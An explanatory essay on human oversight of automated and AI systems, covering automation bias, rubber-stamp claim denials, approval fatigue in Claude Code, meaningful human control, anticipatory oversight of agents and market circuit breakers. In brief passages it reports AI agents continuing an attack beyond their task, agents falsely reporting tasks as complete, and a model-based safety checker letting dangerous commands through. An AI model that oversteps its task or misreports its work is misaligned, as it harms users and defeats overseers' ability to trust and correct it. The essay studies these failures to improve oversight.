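Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it adequately. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that result from it. A caseworker makes an error of commission if she follows wrong advice, such as a mistaken fraud warning, and an error of omission if she misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it, such as a forged payslip.

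Much of the evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can compare a clinician's answer with a known diagnosis. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which wrong computer advice raised the risk of a wrong clinical judgement by 26%. At that rate, a doctor who would misjudge 10 patients in 100 without advice would misjudge about 13 if given wrong advice.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues that found a much larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, using a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly made by a new AI product. The first ten of these ratings were correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

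The last column of this table multiplies out the results for those 40 images:

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 25 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | about 26 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | between 28 and 29 |

Someone who accepted every suggestion without looking at an image would have got 28 right. The less experienced radiologists scored lower because they rejected about a fifth of the good suggestions and followed most of the bad ones. Only the very experienced radiologists scored higher than 28, and the difference was small.

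These results probably exaggerate the harm that wrong advice does. They compare it with right advice, not with no advice, so part of the drop may come from losing useful help. *Augmentation or erosion?* also warns against applying the figures directly to practice, since the product was simulated. It was wrong three times in ten, and few hospitals would keep a real product with that error rate.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, reports a much better balance between the gains from correct feedback and the losses from wrong feedback. Participants interpreted the images before they saw any AI feedback and could then change their answers. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. If those effects didn't depend on the AI's error rate, the feedback would improve accuracy on average as long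 as it was right more than about 26% of the time. For the students, who gained 13.0 points from correct feedback and lost 9.6 from wrong feedback, the threshold would be about 42%.

Software can improve people's decisions on average and still leave them unable to tell when they need help. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when the software suggested the right answer and 40.0% when it suggested the wrong one, but their confidence did not rise and fall with the software's accuracy. An agency that asked its caseworkers to refer only the files they felt unsure about might miss many bad decisions.

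Distrust doesn't reliably stop people from following wrong advice either. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants reported less trust in the incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes an experiment with chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice even after learning that the system was unreliable. These findings cast doubt on how much the EU will achieve by requiring providers to enable human overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on automated output, a requirement examined in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025).

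*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), however, found nine studies that detected the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine studies used paid online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, and gave them unfamiliar tasks such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence of bias was much weaker or absent when professionals did the kind of task they do at work. The nurses' study contrasts its result with a 2025 study in which 223 dermatologists relied mostly on their own judgement, and relied more on correct advice than on incorrect advice.

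People can also trust a machine too little. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found reports of over-reliance or related biases in ten of them, but it also describes clinicians who dismissed alerts or lost confidence in a system after seeing it make a mistake, even though it was still performing as expected. (The other 47 studies aren't evidence against automation bias, since many may not have looked for it.)

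The evidence on whether time pressure causes automation bias is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites one study in which time pressure made people rely on automation more and another in which it made them rely on it less. A reviewer with extra time can check a decision but may have no reason to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for their decisions.

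### Overseers with nothing to choose

Designers can reduce reviewers' mistakes by giving them fewer options. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects people's sense of moral responsibility.

The 274 participants each watched ten videos from a delivery drone. In each video the drone got into trouble, for instance in bad weather, and an alarm signalled that the participant should take over. Ten seconds later the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. The participant had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, a simulated AI left all six actions available, or only four, two or one, and greyed out the rest as unsafe. It always kept the right action available, except in the tenth video, where the drone crashed whatever the participant did. Afterwards participants rated, on a seven-point scale, how responsible they,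 the AI and its developer were.

People who had only one available action felt less responsible than those who had two, four or six. Those three groups did not differ significantly from each other. The people with one action also felt that they had known less and had done less to cause the crash. They did not hold the developer more responsible.

Participants who were left with only one button decided faster and more accurately than the other groups, but the AI accounted for their accuracy, since that button was always correct in the first nine rounds. Reducing six actions to two brought no significant gain. The AI removed the least suitable options first, and participants may already have been able to rule those out without its help.

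The experiment measured how responsible participants felt, not how responsible they were. In this case the feeling seems accurate, because a person with one button and a few seconds contributes very little. In theory participants could reject every action, but they did so in under 2% of decisions, and rejecting them all couldn't have saved the drone. Faas and colleagues call this a pseudo-choice and warn designers against using such choices to make oversight look real.

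The participants were novices and no real drone was at risk, so professionals might react differently. The study also didn't test whether people who feel less responsible check less carefully. But the finding is still a problem for any agency that employs reviewers so that somebody will answer for its decisions. If the agency tries to prevent mistakes by removing reviewers' choices, they have little to answer for, and if preventing mistakes is its only aim, it has to explain why it needs reviewers at all.

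### Approval in bulk

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published an investigation into how the American health insurer Cigna rejected claims. Insurance rules in many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. The investigation reported that Cigna used an algorithm called PXDX to compare each diagnosis with a list of tests and treatments that the company considered suitable for it. Former employees said that doctors then signed denials for the mismatches in batches, without opening the patients' files. One said that signing 50 denials took ten seconds.

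Company records showed that doctors issued over 300,000 such denials in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes each, the denials would have taken 25,000 hours, the full-time work of roughly 70 doctors for the two months. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the system, told ProPublica that reviewing each rejection by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and require many more doctors.

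Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It denied that the process let doctors reject claims without examining them, and said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. It also said that these reviews happen after treatment, so they don't prevent anyone from getting care. Two members later sued the company in California. According to The Hospitalist, they accuse it of failing to give claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require.

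If the former employees are right, Cigna's doctors had no patient records in front of them, so they had nothing to check the algorithm's output against. In that case, automation bias is the wrong explanation, and training the doctors to be more sceptical would have made no difference. The radiologists in the mammogram study, by contrast, could see the images and still followed bad suggestions.

One patient's case shows how a proper review could change a decision. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary". On appeal, a second company doctor upheld the refusal because the patient had no previous record of a deficiency, although he could hardly have had one without a test. An outside reviewer then read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

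That review came seven months after the test, and only because van Terheyden persisted. Cigna expected just 5% of patients to appeal PXDX denials. A later ProPublica report covers a different part of Cigna's business, requests for advance approval under its Medicare Advantage plans. Patients appealed about one in five of those refusals and won about 80% of the appeals. At those rates, out of 1,000 refusals, about 160 would be reversed and 800 never re-examined. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so 80% is not a safe estimate of the share of wrong refusals among the other 800. Estimating that share would require checking a random sample of them.

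Approval can also become a habit even when the reviewer has all the information. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the rate at 97%.

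If 97 commands in 100 are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97% of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To measure how well people check, researchers need to know which commands should have been refused. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

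An automated checker, itself built on a language model, blocked 937 of the same dangerous commands and missed 116. The testers caught six of those 116, but would have caught about 16 if their catches had been unrelated to the checker's. Adding the testers to the checker would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%, partly because the testers tended to miss the same commands as the checker.

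Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, because users who accept automatic checks can leave its agent running for longer. The testers also knew that they were being evaluated, though not on what, and were not risking their own code. The checker also has weaknesses that don't show up in the study. In an earlier test, it missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic says the checker is no substitute for careful human review where the stakes are high.

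### When a human check works

Claude Code users accept almost every permission request, but they reject 39% of the plans it presents. Some of those rejections must be matters of taste, such as how to organise a program, but people evidently do exercise judgement when a question is rare and concerns something they understand and care about. A plan also covers many later actions, so reviewing it carefully once can replace dozens of hurried approvals.

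Reviewers need information that doesn't come from the machine. Van Terheyden's outside reviewer had the medical record, and a caseworker dealing with the hostel residents would need the charity's notes. If she sees only "duplicate payment, block?", she can only agree or guess.

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduced over-reliance in research cited by *Trusting the Tool*. This may be one reason why wrong feedback did so much less harm in the radiography study than in the mammogram study, although the two differ in too many other ways to be sure. Explanations from the AI are less dependable. According to the same paper, they can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A link to the payslip that shows a claimant's earnings would help, because a reviewer can check it in seconds. A fluent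 paragraph on why the claim looks suspicious might only make the refusal more convincing.

Careful review takes time, so people can do it for only a small share of decisions. With 1,000 hours, caseworkers who spend ten minutes on each file can review 6,000 of the million claims. If the agency picks the files at random and 1% of decisions are wrong, the caseworkers will find at most about 60 errors. If it can pick files in which a fifth of the decisions are wrong, they could find up to 1,200. But any method of picking files will miss some kinds of error, so the agency should still pick some of the 6,000 at random.

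Reviewers also need authority beyond the individual case, which the tribunals in the Robodebt cases lacked. A caseworker who finds the same mistake in five files should be able to suspend all similar decisions while someone investigates, and her manager shouldn't count the delay against her. Cigna did roughly the opposite when it sent its doctors monthly scorecards of how fast they had cleared PXDX cases.

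An agency can test its own reviewers as Anthropic did, by adding a few decisions it knows to be wrong to their work without letting those decisions take effect. If caseworkers catch nine in ten, their approval is worth waiting for. If they catch one in seven, their approval is close to a formality, and the agency should give them fewer files or better information before it tells claimants that a person has reviewed their case.

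## Limits and stopping rules set before the machine acts

If people review a plan more carefully than fifty separate actions, it may be best to settle most questions before an automated system starts. It is then unclear how much control they have while the system runs without anyone approving its actions.

### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and many governments have long agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" over lethal weapons, but they had no detailed theory of what this required of engineers and lawmakers. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. The word "meaningful" excludes someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on, because he adds nothing to the decision even though his action is required. Kozlovski (2025) notes in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human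 control* that the same worry arises when people have to supervise systems that work much faster and on a much larger scale than they do.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from a theory of free will by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On this theory, a person controls an action if the process that produces it responds to reasons and is her own. An agoraphobic man may know that he should help someone in trouble in the street but be unable to go outside, so he lacks the kind of control that responsibility requires. If a machine is part of the process by which people act, similar conditions can apply to the people and the machine together.

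The first condition, *tracking*, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. We can check this by asking what the system would have done if the reasons or the facts had been different. Suppose a commander wants to spare children. A weapon tracks her reason if it holds its fire because it has detected children, but not if it holds its fire because its camera is broken. In one machine learning case, a program trained to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies relied on snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. The rule against double payment had the same flaw, because it tracked bank accounts when its designers cared about people.

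The second condition is *tracing*. At least one person who designs or uses the system must understand what it can do, and understand that others may rightly hold her to account for its effects. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving. The driver can't control the car when it crashes, but we trace his responsibility back to his choice to drink.

The same person has to meet both parts of this condition. Suppose that programmers know a weapon often misidentifies its targets, but consider its use the commanders' responsibility. The commanders accept that responsibility, but believe the weapon is reliable. Then nobody is well placed to prevent the mistake.

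Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. Some critics of autonomous weapons, such as Peter Asaro, insist on a human decision shortly before every attack. Mark Roorda thinks it is enough for commanders to follow NATO's existing targeting procedures. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that people can exercise control from a distance and in advance, but doubt that current procedures ensure it. A commander would have to judge, among other things, whether the weapon can obey the laws of war in that place, whether the enemy could tamper with its software and whether her staff could switch it off in time. People can also gain control by changing the machine's surroundings. For example, a car that can't cope with cyclists may be acceptable in a lane they can't enter.

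A system under meaningful human control can still do wrong. If a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack, the weapon does what she wants and she is plainly to blame, so both conditions hold. By the same reasoning, Robodebt was arguably under meaningful human control, because the software produced the savings that officials wanted and some of them had legal advice about what was wrong with it. A critic could answer that Parliament's reasons were the relevant ones, and that the scheme broke Parliament's law. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people may disagree about whose reasons count, and their conditions don't resolve that disagreement.

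### An agenda for the agent

Baum and colleagues apply this theory to AI agents by distinguishing *proximal* from *distal* reasons. Proximal reasons concern the action at hand, such as braking for this pedestrian. Distal reasons are broader plans, values and duties, such as getting home safely rather than quickly. A self-driving car could respond perfectly to proximal reasons at every junction and still make the trip in a way its passenger would reject.

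Their main example is the research leader whose agent handles her correspondence. It declines each meeting for a decent reason, because the slot is taken, the topic is minor or she doesn't know the person. But students tend to ask at short notice, so they get most of the refusals, and by the end of the week some have lost their supervision. The agent also forwards an unpublished manuscript to several people, each of whom has some reason to see it. After half a dozen such messages, confidential work is circulating more widely than she would have allowed.

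To prevent this, Baum and colleagues propose anticipatory oversight, which means exercising human control by fixing rules, limits and escalation conditions before an agent acts. The leader writes what they call a normative agenda, with four kinds of content:

- purposes, such as keeping her free for research, and which of them come first;
- boundaries, such as which files the agent may send and to whom;
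- considerations to weigh when the rules don't settle a case, such as her duty to her students;
- escalation triggers, such as "ask me before you decline the same student twice".

She doesn't have to foresee everything, which is the main difference from building in all the judgement at design time. She writes the agenda, the agent works under it, and she reads the record for patterns. When she notices how many students the agent turned away, she discovers a priority she had never put into words and adds it to the agenda. Baum and colleagues call this cycle a spiral because each round should improve the agenda. A round may take a day or several months.

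Her correction to the agenda comes too late for the first students, who have already lost their meetings. That may be tolerable when the harm is a missed meeting, but not when it is a night without a bed. Baum and colleagues suggest testing draft agendas on simulated work first, but this only helps with situations that someone thinks to simulate.

An agenda also needs a way to make the agent follow it. Engineers can train the model to respond to such instructions, build restrictions into the agent's own software, or set external limits that work whatever the model decides. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine, and Claude repeatedly sold metal cubes for less than they cost. A later version at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5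 and ordered live fish. An external limit, such as a till that refused any sale below cost, would have prevented the cube sales and the PlayStation giveaway without improving Claude's judgement. To prevent the fish order, the owner would have needed to foresee it or require approval for every new kind of product.

### Four ways to fail

Baum and colleagues distinguish four failures according to where they occur in the cycle, and say who has to answer for each. The examples in this table apply them to the students' meetings:

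| Failure | Example | Who has to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The leader never writes that students take priority | The leader |
| Translation | The software turns her duty to students into a crude keyword filter | The provider |
| Compliance | The agent has the instruction in usable form and declines the students anyway | The provider |
| Inspection | Nobody checks the record for patterns | The leader, or the provider if the record is unreadable |

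Agents at OpenAI showed a compliance failure when they recognised that an attack was outside their task and carried on. The research leader might miss such a failure if she relied on her agent's own reports. Baum and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Natalie Shapira and colleagues in which agents said they had completed tasks when the state of the computer showed they hadn't.

### Responsibility gaps

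Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines which learn create a *responsibility gap*. We don't normally hold people responsible for what they could neither foresee nor control, and the makers of a learning machine may be unable to foresee or control what it does. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in 2007. He thought that if an autonomous aircraft bombed soldiers who had surrendered, it would be unfair to blame the programmers or the commander for the machine's decision, and it would make no sense to punish the machine. He concluded that using such weapons would be unethical, because somebody must be responsible for deaths in war.

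Baum and colleagues reply by distinguishing answering for a harm from being blamed for it. They adopt the *strict moral answerability* of their co-author, the philosopher Maximilian Kiener, who holds that anyone whose role obliges her to guard against a certain kind of harm must answer for it when it happens, even if she did nothing wrong. A student who lost his supervision can demand an explanation from the leader. She might justify the refusals, or admit that the agenda was faulty but argue that she couldn't reasonably have known. If she can do neither, she may deserve blame.

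The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can't be answerable for a harm they couldn't foresee, because they had no opportunity to respond to the reasons against it. Kiener replies that they had an earlier opportunity, when they could have taken precautions against that type of harm. The provider may also be answerable, but that doesn't make the leader any less so. On this view, the usual problem with AI agents is that many people are responsible, rather than no one.

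This closes the gap partly by setting a lower standard than Sparrow's. He wanted someone who could justly be blamed for the soldiers' deaths, and a commander who explains them fully but is blameless does not meet that standard. Baum and colleagues also leave open who should pay compensation. An explanation still has some value, because an agency that must explain every wrongful suspension has to keep the records needed to do so.

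A bigger limitation is that their account covers only one person supervising one or more agents. They say that extending it to institutions, or to systems in which agents negotiate with one another, would need further work. So it does not yet apply to a benefits agency or to the 1,200 agents at OpenAI, where it is hardest to say who should be held responsible.

### Luck and the appearance of control

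Two research leaders might write the same agenda with the same care, yet one has an uneventful year while the other's agent leaks a manuscript in a way neither leader had thought of. It seems unfair to treat the second leader as negligent because of bad luck. Baum and colleagues reply that both leaders are answerable for what their agents do, however things turn out, but that answering for it doesn't mean admitting fault. If the second leader could not reasonably have anticipated the leak, she has an excuse.

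That seems right in principle, but it only works if people can tell a careless agenda from an unlucky one. After the leak, the missing rule will look obvious. She would be in a better position if she had kept a dated record of the risks she considered and why she accepted them.

The other objection is that an agency could produce agendas, inspection records and revision dates without changing anything the system does, and that these can create an illusion of control. Baum and colleagues concede that their method can't prevent this, but think it makes the pretence easier to detect. A real agenda includes reasons as well as rules, and a real inspection involves comparing many actions with those reasons. The person in charge also remains answerable, whatever paperwork she has completed.

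The tracking condition suggests a more direct test, in which the agency changes one item in the agenda and runs the system on old files. If the system's decisions stay the same where they ought to change, the agenda isn't controlling it. The agency can also count how often an inspection has led to a revision. If none has after two years, either the first draft needed no changes or nobody is really inspecting it.

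Baum and colleagues think that agents in use today probably don't meet the requirements they set out. Where effective oversight of a high-risk agent depends on those requirements, they think people should put off using the agent until the requirements can be met.

### How many alarms a trigger raises

An escalation trigger sends only the actions that look doubtful to human reviewers, so it should need far less labour than reviewing everything. How much less depends mainly on how often it flags innocent actions.

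Suppose an agent takes 1,000,000 actions and 1,000 of them (0.1%) are wrong. A filter catches 900 of the wrong actions (90%) and misses 100. It also flags 9,990 (1%) of the 999,000 correct actions. That makes 10,890 flags, of which about 8% are for wrong actions. People would need 363 hours to review them at two minutes each.

This is about a hundredth of the time needed to review every action. But a reviewer will find nothing wrong with eleven flags out of twelve, so she is likely to stop looking carefully. If reviewers recognise only half of the 900 wrong actions, the number that get through rises from 100 to 550.

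This table shows what happens if the agency changes the filter or the agent:

| Arrangement | Flags | Share that are real | Hours of review | Wrong actions missed by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original filter | 10,890 | 8% | 363 | 100 |
| Filter wrongly flags 0.1% instead of 1% | 1,899 | 47% | 63 | 100 |
| Filter catches 99% but wrongly flags 5% | 50,940 | 2% | 1,698 | 10 |
| Original filter, agent makes a tenth of the errors | 10,089 | 0.9% | 336 | 10 |

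Reducing false alarms saves the most time. Making the agent ten times more accurate saves very little, because nearly all the flags were already false. Reviewers would then find fewer than one real error in a hundred flags.

The more sensitive filter catches 90 extra wrong actions but takes 1,335 extra hours of review, or nearly 15 hours for each. The original filter needed 24 minutes of review for each wrong action it caught. Fifteen hours is far too long to spend preventing a badly worded letter, but it is worth spending to keep a family from losing their home. So the agency shouldn't use one threshold for everything. It could flag benefit suspensions at the slightest doubt and let most letters through.

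The calculation also assumes that flagged actions are held until someone reviews them. If the agent carries on in the meantime, the trigger only alerts the reviewer, and the 363 hours of review become part of the delay in stopping the agent.

### Brakes in financial markets

Financial markets have the longest record of automatic limits on automated decisions. American exchanges have had a market-wide trading halt since 1988, following the crash of 1987. It did not trigger during the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour.

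According to a joint report that September by the two federal regulators of American markets, the trouble began in an already nervous market. At 2:32 p.m. a fund company started to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program with a target of selling 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. If 10,000 contracts had traded in that minute, the target for the next was 900, and if volume rose to 40,000, the target rose to 3,600.

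Trading volume was a poor guide to how much the market could absorb. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, began passing the same contracts back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The extra volume made the fund's program sell faster. It finished selling in about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of similar size had taken more than five hours.

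At 2:45:28 an automatic brake at the futures exchange stopped trading in these contracts for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose. But individual shares had no such brake. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy had switched off their programs because the prices looked wrong, and some shares in large companies traded for a penny. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below those before the crash.

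Economists still disagree about the causes, and a London trader later pleaded guilty to placing fake orders on that day. But the crash comes closer than Knight, Robodebt or the OpenAI attack to a wrong that appears only in the combined effect of many actions. A firm acts sensibly when it stops buying because prices make no sense, but if every firm does so at once, no buyers are left. The fund's program was more at fault, because a program that sells regardless of price is badly designed even for a normal day.

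Regulators then added more limits on trading. The first was a five-minute pause for any large company's share that moved 10% in five minutes. Since 2013 exchanges have instead refused trades outside a band around each share's recent average price, usually 5% either way for the largest companies. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. A fall of 7% in the S&P 500 normally stops the whole market for 15 minutes. From 2011 brokers also had to check orders automatically before sending them, and block any that exceeded a set limit or looked like mistakes. When Knight failed in 2012, it had a limit that wasn't connected to its router.

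Evidence on whether the halts work is mixed. The most striking evidence for them is the recovery after the five-second pause in 2010, but that was one event, and the price might have recovered anyway. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the market-wide halt stopped trading on four days. A working group of exchanges and other firms concluded that the halts had calmed trading without doing harm. But the exchanges were assessing their own rules, and we can't know what would have happened on those days without the halts. On 16 March, trading stopped after the market fell 7%, and the market still closed 12% down.

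Halts can also make things worse. On 24 August 2015 the price bands caused nearly 1,300 halts, mostly in funds that trade like shares. Because trading in so many funds kept stopping and starting, traders found it hard to work out what the funds were worth, and some funds sold for far less than the shares they held. The exchanges later changed how trading resumes after a halt. In January 2016 China introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day at 7%. On the fourth day of trading, prices reached both limits within half an hour, probably in part because investors hurried to sell before the market closed. The regulator suspended the scheme that night.

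A limit can change the behaviour it is meant to restrain. People who know where the threshold is may rush to act before it stops them, and an AI agent that knows its daily quota will run out at noon might do the same.

### Irreversible and individually harmless acts

Market circuit breakers have advantages that an agency or an army can't rely on. Everyone can see the price, a five-minute pause usually does little harm, and exchanges can cancel the worst trades afterwards. If a benefits system stops completely, nobody gets paid, so its designers have to choose a safer fallback, such as continuing last month's payments and making no new suspensions.

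A stopping rule triggered by harm can't prevent the first harmful act, which may be irreversible. Even if an engineer could stop an autonomous weapon immediately after its first wrongful attack, people would already be dead. Limits on irreversible acts therefore have to apply before the machine acts. Designers can forbid such acts, require approval for them, or delay them so that they can still be cancelled. If the research leader's agent held every attachment for an hour, she could still recall the manuscript. But a delay would defeat the purpose of a system that shoots down incoming missiles.

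Acts that are harmless one by one cause the opposite problem, because none of them activates the brake. Forwarding the manuscript once is acceptable, and so is forwarding it again. A trigger could track how often the agent forwards the same file, or what share of the meetings it refuses involve students, but only if someone has thought to track these things.

A general limit on quantity requires less foresight. Suppose an agency normally suspends 100 claims a day and sets a daily maximum of 200. Whatever the fault, a bad update can then wrongly suspend at most 200 claims before someone has to look. The maximum would not have helped the claimant whose form spent three extra days in each of eight offices, because none of those offices did anything unusual.

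### The law in late 2026

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limitations, watch for malfunctions, disregard or reverse its output, and bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or similar control. These measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to competent people.

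Gardhouse and colleagues note that lawmakers have postponed these duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including deciding who is eligible for public benefits, and the later date is for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts. An agent that handles a researcher's e-mail probably isn't high-risk, so Article 14 wouldn't apply to it.

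Lawyers also disagree about whether the article suits agents. Gardhouse and colleagues think its approach fits badly with systems meant to work largely without people. Baum and colleagues argue that setting and revising an agenda can be part of effective oversight, but they note that it is unclear whether writing a detailed agenda could count as substantially modifying a high-risk system. An organisation that makes such a modification takes on the heavier duties of a provider, so if detailed agendas do count, careful organisations will have a reason to write less detailed ones.

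No treaty yet sets specific limits on autonomous weapons. At a conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave a group of government experts two years to "elaborate" an instrument. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (Anews, 2026) reports that the group may also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026, and 163 states had backed negotiations in a vote of a UN General Assembly committee the month before the conference.

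The convention has 128 members and decides by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed negotiations on binding rules. According to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, activists accused Russia and the United States of preventing stronger language.

The experts can start from an existing draft, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) described in August 2026 as a sound basis for a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. The ICRC wants to prohibit those whose effects are unpredictable and those that directly target people. An unpredictable weapon would also fail the tracing condition, since nobody could understand beforehand what it might do. Until states agree on such a treaty, only the general laws of war and each country's own limits apply to autonomous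 weapons.
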